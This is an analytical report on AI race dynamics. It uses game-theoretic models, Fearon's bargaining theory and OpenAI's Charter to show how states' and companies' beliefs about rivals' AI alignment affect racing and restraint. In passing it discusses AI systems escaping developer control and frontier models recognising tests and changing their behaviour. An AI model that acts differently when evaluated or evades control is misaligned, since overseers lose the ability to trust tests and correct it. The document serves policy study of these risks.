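# How confidence in rivals' AI alignment affects trust and bargaining between states and AI companies

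## What it means to trust a rival's AI

States and companies are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. The main state rivals are the United States and China, and the companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. Each competitor has to decide how fast to develop AI, whether to hold back, and whether to make a deal with the others. Those decisions depend partly on how it judges its rivals' AI systems. A government may fear that a rival will lose control of a powerful system, but it may also fear that the rival will stay in control of it.

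Alignment means the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developer or operator intends, which is close to the narrow technical definition in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025). Those intentions need not be good for anyone else. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the goals of everybody the system affects. In one of its examples, a man named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model works, but political polarization rises sharply and Mark changes nothing, so the system has direct alignment without social alignment. In this report, "confidence in a rival's alignment" refers to direct alignment and means the probability that one actor assigns to a competitor's AI being aligned with that competitor.

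### Three questions about a rival

Trusting a rival's AI partly means trusting it to obey its developer. For a rival, loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI acts against its developer's intentions and harms others too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That would take capable systems, a propensity to use their capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people cede control passively. It finds that today's systems use limited control-undermining abilities in some scenarios, but does not treat this as evidence that current systems could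 cause a full loss of control.

An AI that obeys a hostile developer creates domination risk, the risk that the developer uses it to coerce or subdue others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this risk requires a fair degree of alignment, because nobody can carry out a conquest with an AI that ignores orders.

Suppose country B builds an AI that can enter almost any computer network, and B's leaders tell it to study country A's power grid without touching it. A badly aligned system might spread through the grid anyway and black out both countries. A well-aligned system would follow the instruction, but it would also switch off A's grid, and only A's, if B's leaders told it to.

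Some invented numbers show how the two risks trade off. Suppose A thinks that a disobedient AI would cause a disaster half the time, and that B would turn an obedient one against A 30 percent of the time. If A's confidence in B's alignment rises from 60 to 90 percent, the loss-of-control risk falls from 20 to 5 percent, while the domination risk rises from 18 to 27 percent. The total drops from 38 to 32 percent, which is mildly good news for A. If A instead puts the chance of hostile use at 70 percent, the same rise in confidence increases the domination risk from 42 to 63 percent and the total from 62 to 68 percent. If A counts both harms as equally bad, B's success at alignment reassures A only when A thinks a disobedient AI is more likely to cause a disaster than B is to turn an obedient one against A.

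Researchers disagree about how dangerous a disobedient AI would be. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an objection from Sharadin, who doubts that extreme power serves most goals better than moderate power and notes that seizing it has downsides. They reply that these downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior system. If Sharadin is right, A has less to fear from B failing to align its AI and relatively more to fear from B succeeding.

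Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between the two dangers that depends on context, and they allow that some alignment methods could in principle avoid making misuse easier. Building an AI to refuse orders to subdue other countries would be one such method. But they also argue that many current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

A rival's AI may not stay aligned, and its owner's intentions may not stay the same, as both grow more powerful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that success in aligning an AI may not last, especially if the system must compete with powerful misaligned ones. A government that sincerely wants nothing from its neighbours today may want a lot from them once nobody can resist it, and different people may be in charge by then. Katzke and Futerman (2024),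 in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would also hold a decisive advantage inside their own country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. After a coup, a rival that had trusted the old government would have to decide again whether to trust the new one.

### Two games

Two simple games from game theory show how such beliefs lead each side to race or hold back. In each table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

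In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races, B races for the same reason, and each gets 1. Learning more about B's plans does not help, since racing is A's best move either way.

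In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race otherwise.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here there are two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and expectations decide between them. The numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence has this shape because the winner would run a grave risk of war, of losing control of the machine, and of losing its own political system. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone, which would make restraint the best choice in every case. The version above follows their verbal definition.)

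They also argue that trust need not be complete. With these payoffs, A should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than one in nine. That threshold is low largely because A's payoff is only as bad as 0 if it holds back and B does not. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, and such a state would regard being at a rival's mercy as about the worst thing that could happen to it. If that payoff were −20 and the others stayed the same, A would need to be about 72 percent sure that B would hold back. So the case for cooperation may survive, but A would need much stronger evidence about B.

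Alignment affects the payoffs. In the trust dilemma, a player that races alone gets only 2 because its own AI might turn on it. If B comes to believe that its own AI will obey, B's payoff for racing alone looks more like the 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, and A, seeing B's confidence, has more reason to expect B to race. The formal race models include detailed versions of this argument.

Sometimes the rival's alignment hardly matters. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It builds because 10 percent is the lower risk. Since it considers a Chinese loss of control and a Chinese victory equally bad, whether the Chinese system would obey Beijing does not affect the decision. The decision would be reversed if a credible check on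 whether China was building superintelligence brought the 20 percent below 10.

### Why rational rivals fail to agree

If both sides would prefer restraint, we might expect them to negotiate it. Similarly, war is destructive, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth 48 to A (60 percent of 80) and 32 to B, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 48 and 68.

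One of Fearon's two main answers is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is ordinary, with the 60 percent chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 80 percent chance. An ordinary A would accept 48, but a strong A wants 64. If B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that A is ordinary, B gets about 41 on average by offering 48 and only 36 by offering 64. B therefore rationally offers 48 and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. A strong A can't avoid this risk just by announcing its strength, because an ordinary A would make the same announcement.

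*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies this to AI. Satellites can reveal roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms run on it or what the resulting systems can do, and rivals know even less when developers keep their best models internal. As a result, two states could each believe they were ahead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such failures come from strategic incentives to keep information private, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default.

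A developer may not know whether its own AI is aligned, whereas the leaders Fearon describes know their own military strength and hide or exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues note that training rewards a system for what it does, but why it does it remains largely unknown. So even a completely honest developer could hand over everything it had and still leave its rival uncertain.

The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, suppose A is a year away from an AI that would raise its chance of winning a war to 95 percent. A promises that B will keep 40 afterwards, which B would prefer to the 32 it expects from fighting now. But once A has the AI, war is worth only 4 to B, and A can cut B's share to little more than that. B expects this, so it fights before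 A has the AI, even though neither side has hidden anything. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. The mechanism requires a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power, because B loses little by waiting if the shift is slow.

The LessWrong essay applies this argument to AI. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no coalition could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. The essay's author personally estimates the chance of this at above 50 percent for a state that gets there alone. Fearon is more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. B may still fear this outcome, and B's confidence that A's AI is aligned makes the fear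 worse, because A can exploit its lead only if its AI obeys. If B instead expects the AI to escape A's control, A has reason to worry too, and the two have something to bargain about.

More information can also make matters worse. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders were at first uncertain how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew increasingly confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy, and this growing certainty led to war. Similarly, a state would be no safer if it learned for sure that its rival's AI was obedient and that the rival meant to use it.

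### Kinds of evidence

Verification means that another party, or someone acting for it, checks whether a claim about AI is true or a commitment about AI is being kept. Rivals can use four kinds of evidence.

- **The developer's word** is a published promise, policy or test result that outsiders have no independent means to confirm.
- **Behavioural tests** put a system through chosen tasks and record what it does.
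- **Audits with inside access** are structured assessments by an independent body that can see non-public information, such as internal records or unreleased models.
- **Inspection of chips and training** looks at compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI, to find out whether anyone is building a system that an agreement forbids.

Tests bear most directly on whether an AI obeys, but they are less reliable if the AI has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often recognize tests and sometimes change their behavior in response. An auditor with inside access can look for evaluation awareness and can also see what instructions the developer gives its systems, which is some evidence of what the developer wants. An inspector who counts chips learns little about the AI's obedience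 or the developer's aims, but can detect a forbidden training run. None of these methods shows what a government will want in five years. To assess that, researchers look to costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy actor would lose too much by imitating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models these signals for a leading state that privately knows whether it would dominate others.

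Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman the idea of a transparency-security tradeoff, in which monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it exposes the inspected state to attack. They think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work because it would need the very largest data centres, but they concede this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less compute.

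### How companies differ from states

Fearon observes that a central government can threaten reprisals against anyone who uses organized violence inside a well-ordered state, but that no such authority stands above states. Two companies in the same country do have such an authority above them. They can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and a legislature can bind them both, as California did with Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to assess and mitigate loss-of-control threats. Law can serve as what *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) calls a commitment device, which restricts what the parties can do or penalizes them for breaking their word. States must rely on weaker devices, such as the loss of trade and allies.

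Companies also know more about each other than states do. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, according to The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, and people who change employers have a sense of how their old colleagues think and what they take seriously, even if they must keep technical secrets. Two companies can hire the same outside auditor, or a regulator can impose one on both, whereas a state that admits a foreign inspector is showing its facilities to a possible enemy.

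Companies in different countries lack these advantages. An American company and a Chinese one share no legislature and few employees, and each may have to answer to a government that sees the other's government as a military rival.

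## When two states choose between racing and pausing

Two states with no common authority must each decide how fast to develop AI by guessing what the other will do. Researchers have built several formal models of that choice. In all of them, developing AI faster makes it less safe, but the models differ in what each side knows, how bad it is to lose, and whether anyone can decline to race.

### Trading safety for speed

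*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

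A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and so gains nothing from the rival's AI being aligned.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Let n be the number of teams, μ the maximum skill, e the enmity and s the safety level. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or stays at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team picks a safety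 level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams and the same skill and enmity, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

More rivals make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by cutting corners. Information can also increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum skill is 2.

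| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak, since gambling is its best chance of winning. A disaster is therefore likely only when every team is weak. When everyone's skill is public, a strong leader may also take risks, because the runner-up may be close behind. If the gap in skill is Δ and the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the share of a safe win's value that a team loses if its rival wins instead. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up, so the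 leader takes more risk when the runner-up is closer.

There are exceptions, where more information or more teams can reduce the risk. If the maximum skill and the enmity are both 0.5, two teams that know everything face a 67 percent risk, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own skill. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

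The finding that ignorance is safest applies less to AI now than it did in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues justified it by noting that researchers then had little idea which routes would lead to AI. Today's developers test their own models constantly, so in practice they have to decide whether to let rivals see the results.

### What rivals do when they learn each other's capabilities

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5 and 88 percent of the time if it is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows how to build the technology, and high when progress follows predictably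 from effort.

Revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the states are. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from taking risks and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the main numerical case of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety improves a state's odds of winning only slightly, so a close rival gives it less reason to do so.

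They illustrate the effects with cases from the Cold War:

- **A wide gap that stayed secret.** In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4.
- **A small gap that became public.** President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 he sped it up, and the first American satellite followed four months later.
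- **A small gap that stayed secret.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without testing one publicly, and its rivals did not start a race.

These cases show how fast states moved, which is only indirect evidence about safety. They also have other explanations. For instance, South Africa's neighbours had little capacity to build a bomb, whatever they knew.

For AI, the model suggests that openness about capabilities helps most early, when the route is unclear, and can become harmful near the end of a close race. The model covers only openness about capabilities, and knowing how powerful a rival's AI is gives a state no information about whether that AI obeys. In the model, each state's safety level follows from its skill and its enmity, so a rival who knows both can work out the safety level.

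Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests along the way. Each state is then exposed to the other's carelessness as well as its own, and part of the benefit of its own care goes to its rival, so both invest less in safety and the race becomes more dangerous. This scenario fits AI better than one with a single final launch, because both sides would run powerful systems long before either had won.

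### When both sides would rather stop

In these models somebody always builds the technology, but Katzke and Futerman ask whether states would want to. Their trust dilemma rests on the argument that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. But a sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a machine that can defeat any army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. So the assumption that makes winning the race more valuable also makes losing control more likely and more harmful.

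Secrecy does not solve the problem either. America gains no lead if China can steal the results of an American project, and if China cannot steal them, it has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that two states that recognized each other as rational might need only a little verification to keep both holding back. This assumes neither state is sure its own AI would obey, since a state that was sure might rationally race.

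Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when restraint is stable and when it isn't. Their preprint has not been through peer review. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has an 85 percent chance of keeping control of its superintelligence, and a state that pauses before winning keeps control for certain. Four quantities then decide what they do:

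- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner leads.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of uncontrolled AI** is measured against the value of winning safely. A cost of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty** is how much luck affects who wins.

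The combinations fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they face the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table applies the formulas to a few cases and gives the cost of uncontrolled AI at which each world begins and ends.

| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
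| Equal states, winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| The same with more uncertainty (0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| The same as the first, but with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but with a capability gap of 0.2 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

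In the first row, two equal states consider a catastrophe five times as bad as a win is good. This is the Trust case, where each state will pause if it expects the other to. In the second row, luck matters more, and the states are in Safe Harmony. Each pauses whatever it expects the other to do, because a state has less to gain from cutting corners if it might lose anyway.

With the capability gap in the last row, reassurance never decides the outcome. When the cost is 3, the frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races even if it is certain that the frontrunner has paused. Proof of the frontrunner's good faith would only confirm that the laggard has a chance to get ahead. To stop the laggard, somebody would have to convince it that a catastrophe would be worse than it thinks, or give it a share of the benefits. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe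 (2022) find that some laggards are more cautious. A weak laggard, or one in only a moderate rivalry, holds off from using a risky technology for as long as it remains behind.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards conditions in which they would pause, because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes expert statements and opinion polls from 2023 onwards, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has risen, but not how the American or Chinese government weighs a catastrophe against defeat, and the thresholds depend on that ratio. Governments may also have come to value winning more over the same years.

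The model assumes that a state that pauses reduces its risk to zero and that one of the two states still wins in the end. Both assumptions favor pausing, since a real pause might leave some of the risk in place and a real moratorium might leave nobody with superintelligence. The 15 percent risk for a racing state comes from surveys of AI researchers and is the same for both states, so neither can think that its own AI is safer than its rival's.

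### Doubting your own AI and doubting your rival's

The following example is this report's own, uses invented numbers, and lets the two beliefs differ. State A assigns probability p to its own AI being aligned and q to B's being aligned. A gets 1 if it wins with an aligned AI, d if B wins with an aligned AI, and m if both pause. A loses C if there is a catastrophe. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time.

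If A races alone, it gets 1 with probability p and loses C otherwise. Call that T:

T = p − (1 − p)C

If A pauses while B races, everything depends on B's AI. Call that S:

S = qd − (1 − q)C

| A's payoff | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | m | S |
| **A races** | T | (T + S)/2 |

Suppose S is below T and T is below m, which makes this a trust dilemma. If B pauses, A gains m − T by pausing too. If B races, A loses (T − S)/2 by pausing. So A should pause if it thinks that B will pause with a probability of at least

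(T − S) / [(T − S) + 2(m − T)]

Suppose state A values a mutual pause at 0.8, a safe victory for state B at 0.2, and a catastrophe at −2. How sure A must be that B will pause before choosing to pause itself then depends on how likely A thinks each state's AI is to be aligned.

| A's confidence in its own AI (p) | A's confidence in B's AI (q) | How sure A must be that B will pause |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 58% |
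| 85% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |

In the first row T is 0.55 and S is −0.13. If A loses confidence in B's AI alone, T stays the same but S falls to −0.9, because being left behind now means a good chance of dying in B's accident. A therefore needs more assurance that B will pause before it will pause itself. If A loses confidence in its own AI as well, T falls to −0.5. Racing alone is now a bad idea, and A will pause on slight evidence that B will do the same.

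Doubt about whether either side's AI is aligned makes a pause easier to agree on, but doubt about only the rival's makes it harder. A campaign to persuade Washington that Chinese AI is dangerous could therefore hinder an agreement, while evidence that nobody knows how to align such systems could help. In a fourth case, state A is 50 percent confident that its own AI is aligned and 85 percent confident that B's is. A should then pause whatever B does, since it would rather B won.

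The reason for the difference is visible if we subtract S from T:

T − S = p − qd + C(p − q)

This is what A stands to lose by pausing while B races, apart from the factor of one half. If A trusts both AIs equally, p − q is zero and C disappears from the expression. A catastrophe is then equally likely whoever wins, so its cost gives A no reason to want to win. C still affects m − T, the gain from a mutual pause, where a higher C makes restraint more attractive. In the first row of the table, raising the cost of a catastrophe from 2 to 10 lowers A's threshold from 58 to 19 percent.

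With one-sided doubt, a worse catastrophe (a higher C) makes A more eager for a mutual pause but also less willing to let B race alone. The same increase in C from 2 to 10 lowers the threshold only from 74 to 59 percent, and even an infinite C would not lower it below 54 percent.

Confidence in B's alignment makes A more willing to pause in this example because A would find B's victory tolerable. Now suppose A expects B to use an obedient AI to subdue it, and rates that at −3, worse than a catastrophe at −2. If A's confidence in its own AI is 85 percent, raising its confidence in B's from 50 to 85 percent raises the threshold from 86 to 87 percent, so A becomes slightly less willing to pause. The effect changes direction at the point where A considers domination and catastrophe equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues mention the case where domination is worse, describing it as an enmity above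 1, but leave it outside their model. The fear of domination itself has a larger effect, raising the threshold from 58 to 87 percent when A has 85 percent confidence in both AIs. A government with that fear needs evidence about B's intentions more than evidence about B's alignment.

Greater confidence in its own AI always makes it harder for A to pause. When that confidence is above about 93 percent in this example, T is greater than m, and A prefers to race even if it is certain that B will pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

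### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a race that has already begun. He first posted the argument in December 2025. Two states are close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, and each decides whether to deploy first. With probability π the AI is aligned and the first to deploy takes a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. Deployment costs the leader I. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

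- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Suppose the AI is aligned with probability 85 percent, the prize is 1 and deployment costs 0.1. If D is 2, the leader gets 0.45 and the follower gets −0.3. If D is 20, the leader gets −2.25 and the follower gets −3. Deploying first is better than following by 0.75 in both cases, although in the second case both states would be much better off if nobody deployed.

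Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where states deploy at an expected loss, and this region grows as D grows. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive because a state that refrains can expect to survive. A state that waits in the AI race doesn't have that protection, because the other side's accident would destroy it too.

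The algebra is right, and it matches the worked example, where C drops out of one term when p equals q. But that term covers only what A loses if B races. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and leaves out the case where neither deploys. His defense is that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. In an earlier RAND Corporation model, states choose before the race starts, and a high enough cost makes mutual restraint stable. So the disagreement is largely about whether a state can still expect its rival to stop.

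The argument also assumes that waiting does not reduce the danger, which is odd because in Tan's own model π rises with the time spent on safety research. The formula is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 per year, the AI has a 63 percent chance of being aligned after two years and an 86 percent chance after four. Suppose A can deploy after two years, and B will deploy after four if A does not. With the prize and cost as before, deploying gives A about 0.53 − 0.37D, and waiting gives it −0.14D, so waiting is better if D is above about 2.3. A worse disaster does deter A in this case, even though A expects B to win the whole prize. If B would deploy after two years anyway, A gains nothing by waiting and Tan's result holds again. A's best choice therefore depends on how soon B would act, which intelligence agencies can try to find out.

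States can also choose how careful to be while they race, although in Tan's model they can choose only when to deploy. The model of Armstrong and colleagues fixes the value of a disaster at 0 and of a win at 1, so making a disaster worse is equivalent to lowering the enmity. Take two teams that know each other's skill, with a maximum skill of 1, and suppose that losing to a rival is worth nothing. If a disaster is also worth nothing, enmity is 1 and the race ends in disaster 67 percent of the time. If a disaster is as bad as a win is good, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 42 percent. The teams still race, but more carefully, because each fears causing a disaster.

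Tan's argument is stronger when each side thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The advantage of deploying first then includes an extra term, D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It has the same form as C(p − q) in the worked example. If a state gives its own AI an 85 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's 50 percent, and D is 2, it would deploy an AI with no economic value just to prevent the rival from going first. If both states think their own AI is safer, both rush, and at least one of them is wrong. Tan sees similar reasoning in public statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

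Tan thinks that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", could speed up the race if each side believes itself the safer developer, and doubts that it would bring governments together, as many people expect. A faster race seems plausible if the accident appears to result from the other side's incompetence. But a warning shot might also make a government doubt its own AI, which would weaken this effect.

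Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is a liability that falls only on the state or company that deploys an unsafe AI. To work fully, it would have to be twice D, which he concedes nobody could pay if D is the end of the world, and it needs an authority that can collect it. The second is to share the prize, which also helps in the worked example, where raising A's payoff when B wins safely from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the threshold in the first row from 58 to 40 percent. But a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence faces the commitment problem.

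He expects monitoring to work for a while, because a leader that can confirm its rival is years behind has time to slow down and check its systems. When the two get close to the finish, the laggard can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that openness helps rivals when they are far apart but endangers them when they are close.

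### Where the beliefs come from

None of these models explains how a state comes to believe that an AI is aligned. In the two earliest models, teams choose a safety level and know exactly what effect it will have. Roussel and colleagues fix the chance of keeping control at 85 percent for both racers, and say that future work should let each side have its own belief about how bad losing control would be. Tan assumes that a state trusts itself more than its rival, but doesn't say what evidence the state has for this. The worked example also takes p and q as given.

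The same event can affect p and q differently, depending on how A explains it. Suppose one of B's systems escapes its controls. If A concludes that B's engineers are careless, only q falls, and the threshold in the worked example rises from 58 to 74 percent. If A concludes that the methods everyone uses are unreliable, p falls as well, and the threshold drops to 13 percent. A's engineers are probably the best judges of which explanation is right, but they may be reluctant to tell their government that their work has the same flaw.

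A also has to estimate how confident B is that its own AI will obey. If A doubts both systems, it is willing to pause even if the chance that B will pause is only 13 percent. But if B is 95 percent sure that its AI will obey, B will race whether or not A pauses. Shared doubt helps only if each side knows that the other has it. A state that announces its doubts may not be believed, because it has the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes.

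Other omissions matter less for alignment but could change the results. Most of the models have two players who choose once, whereas real governments can start to pause, watch what happens, and change course. The players cannot sabotage a rival's project or, except in Tan's discussion of monitoring, inspect it. The models also treat each state as one person. As Roussel and colleagues point out, an American president faces an election every four years and may discount a catastrophe that would probably happen under somebody else.

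## Company safety promises that depend on competitors

The race models take each side's beliefs about its rival as given. OpenAI and Anthropic have written such beliefs into their safety rules, in promises whose terms depend on what competitors do. OpenAI was also founded partly because of a judgement about a competitor.

### How distrust of Google led to OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December. Musk's later lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really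 bad news".

In these emails, the founders mostly feared that DeepMind's AI would work. They wrote of an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI: artificial general intelligence) under Hassabis. This was a fear of domination, so proof that DeepMind had solved alignment would not have reassured them.

The founders soon had the same fear about each other. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his preferred structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They wrote that they shared his worry about a dictatorship under Hassabis, and so did not want to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk left the board in early 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In the simplest model of Armstrong and colleagues, each extra team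 makes a disaster more likely, so founding a company to keep AGI out of the wrong hands adds to the risk even if the founders are right to distrust their rivals.

The emails are better evidence of what the founders feared than of how DeepMind behaved. Altman was asking Musk to back a new project when he wrote the 2015 message, and the public has seen only the emails that came out in a lawsuit or that OpenAI chose to publish.

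### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In its Charter, published later that year, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

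In theory, a runner-up's promise to join the leader makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public skill levels, if the leader is 0.2 ahead in skill and the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's AI has only a 20 percent chance of working as intended. A runner-up that would gladly join the leader has lower enmity. If its enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise that chance to 50 percent without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. But the leader has to believe that the runner-up will keep its promise.

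The Charter gives a leading company little guidance on whether it would qualify for OpenAI's help. It doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival qualifies, so the decision falls to OpenAI at the moment when saying yes would require it to give up the most. It also doesn't list any evidence that would settle the question. "Value-aligned" presumably describes the rival's intentions and "safety-conscious" its care, and any company that wanted OpenAI out of its way would claim both. Neither term means that the rival's AI would obey its developer. A careful, well-meaning company could still fail to control its AI, and OpenAI's help would have made that failure happen sooner.

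The trigger for OpenAI's promise is also loosely defined. OpenAI wrote that a typical condition might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60 percent chance of building AGI in that time and itself 65 percent. The rival meets the typical condition, but OpenAI expects to finish first and keeps competing. If the rival has made the same promise and also believes it is slightly ahead, neither stops, even if each thinks the other is safe and well-intentioned.

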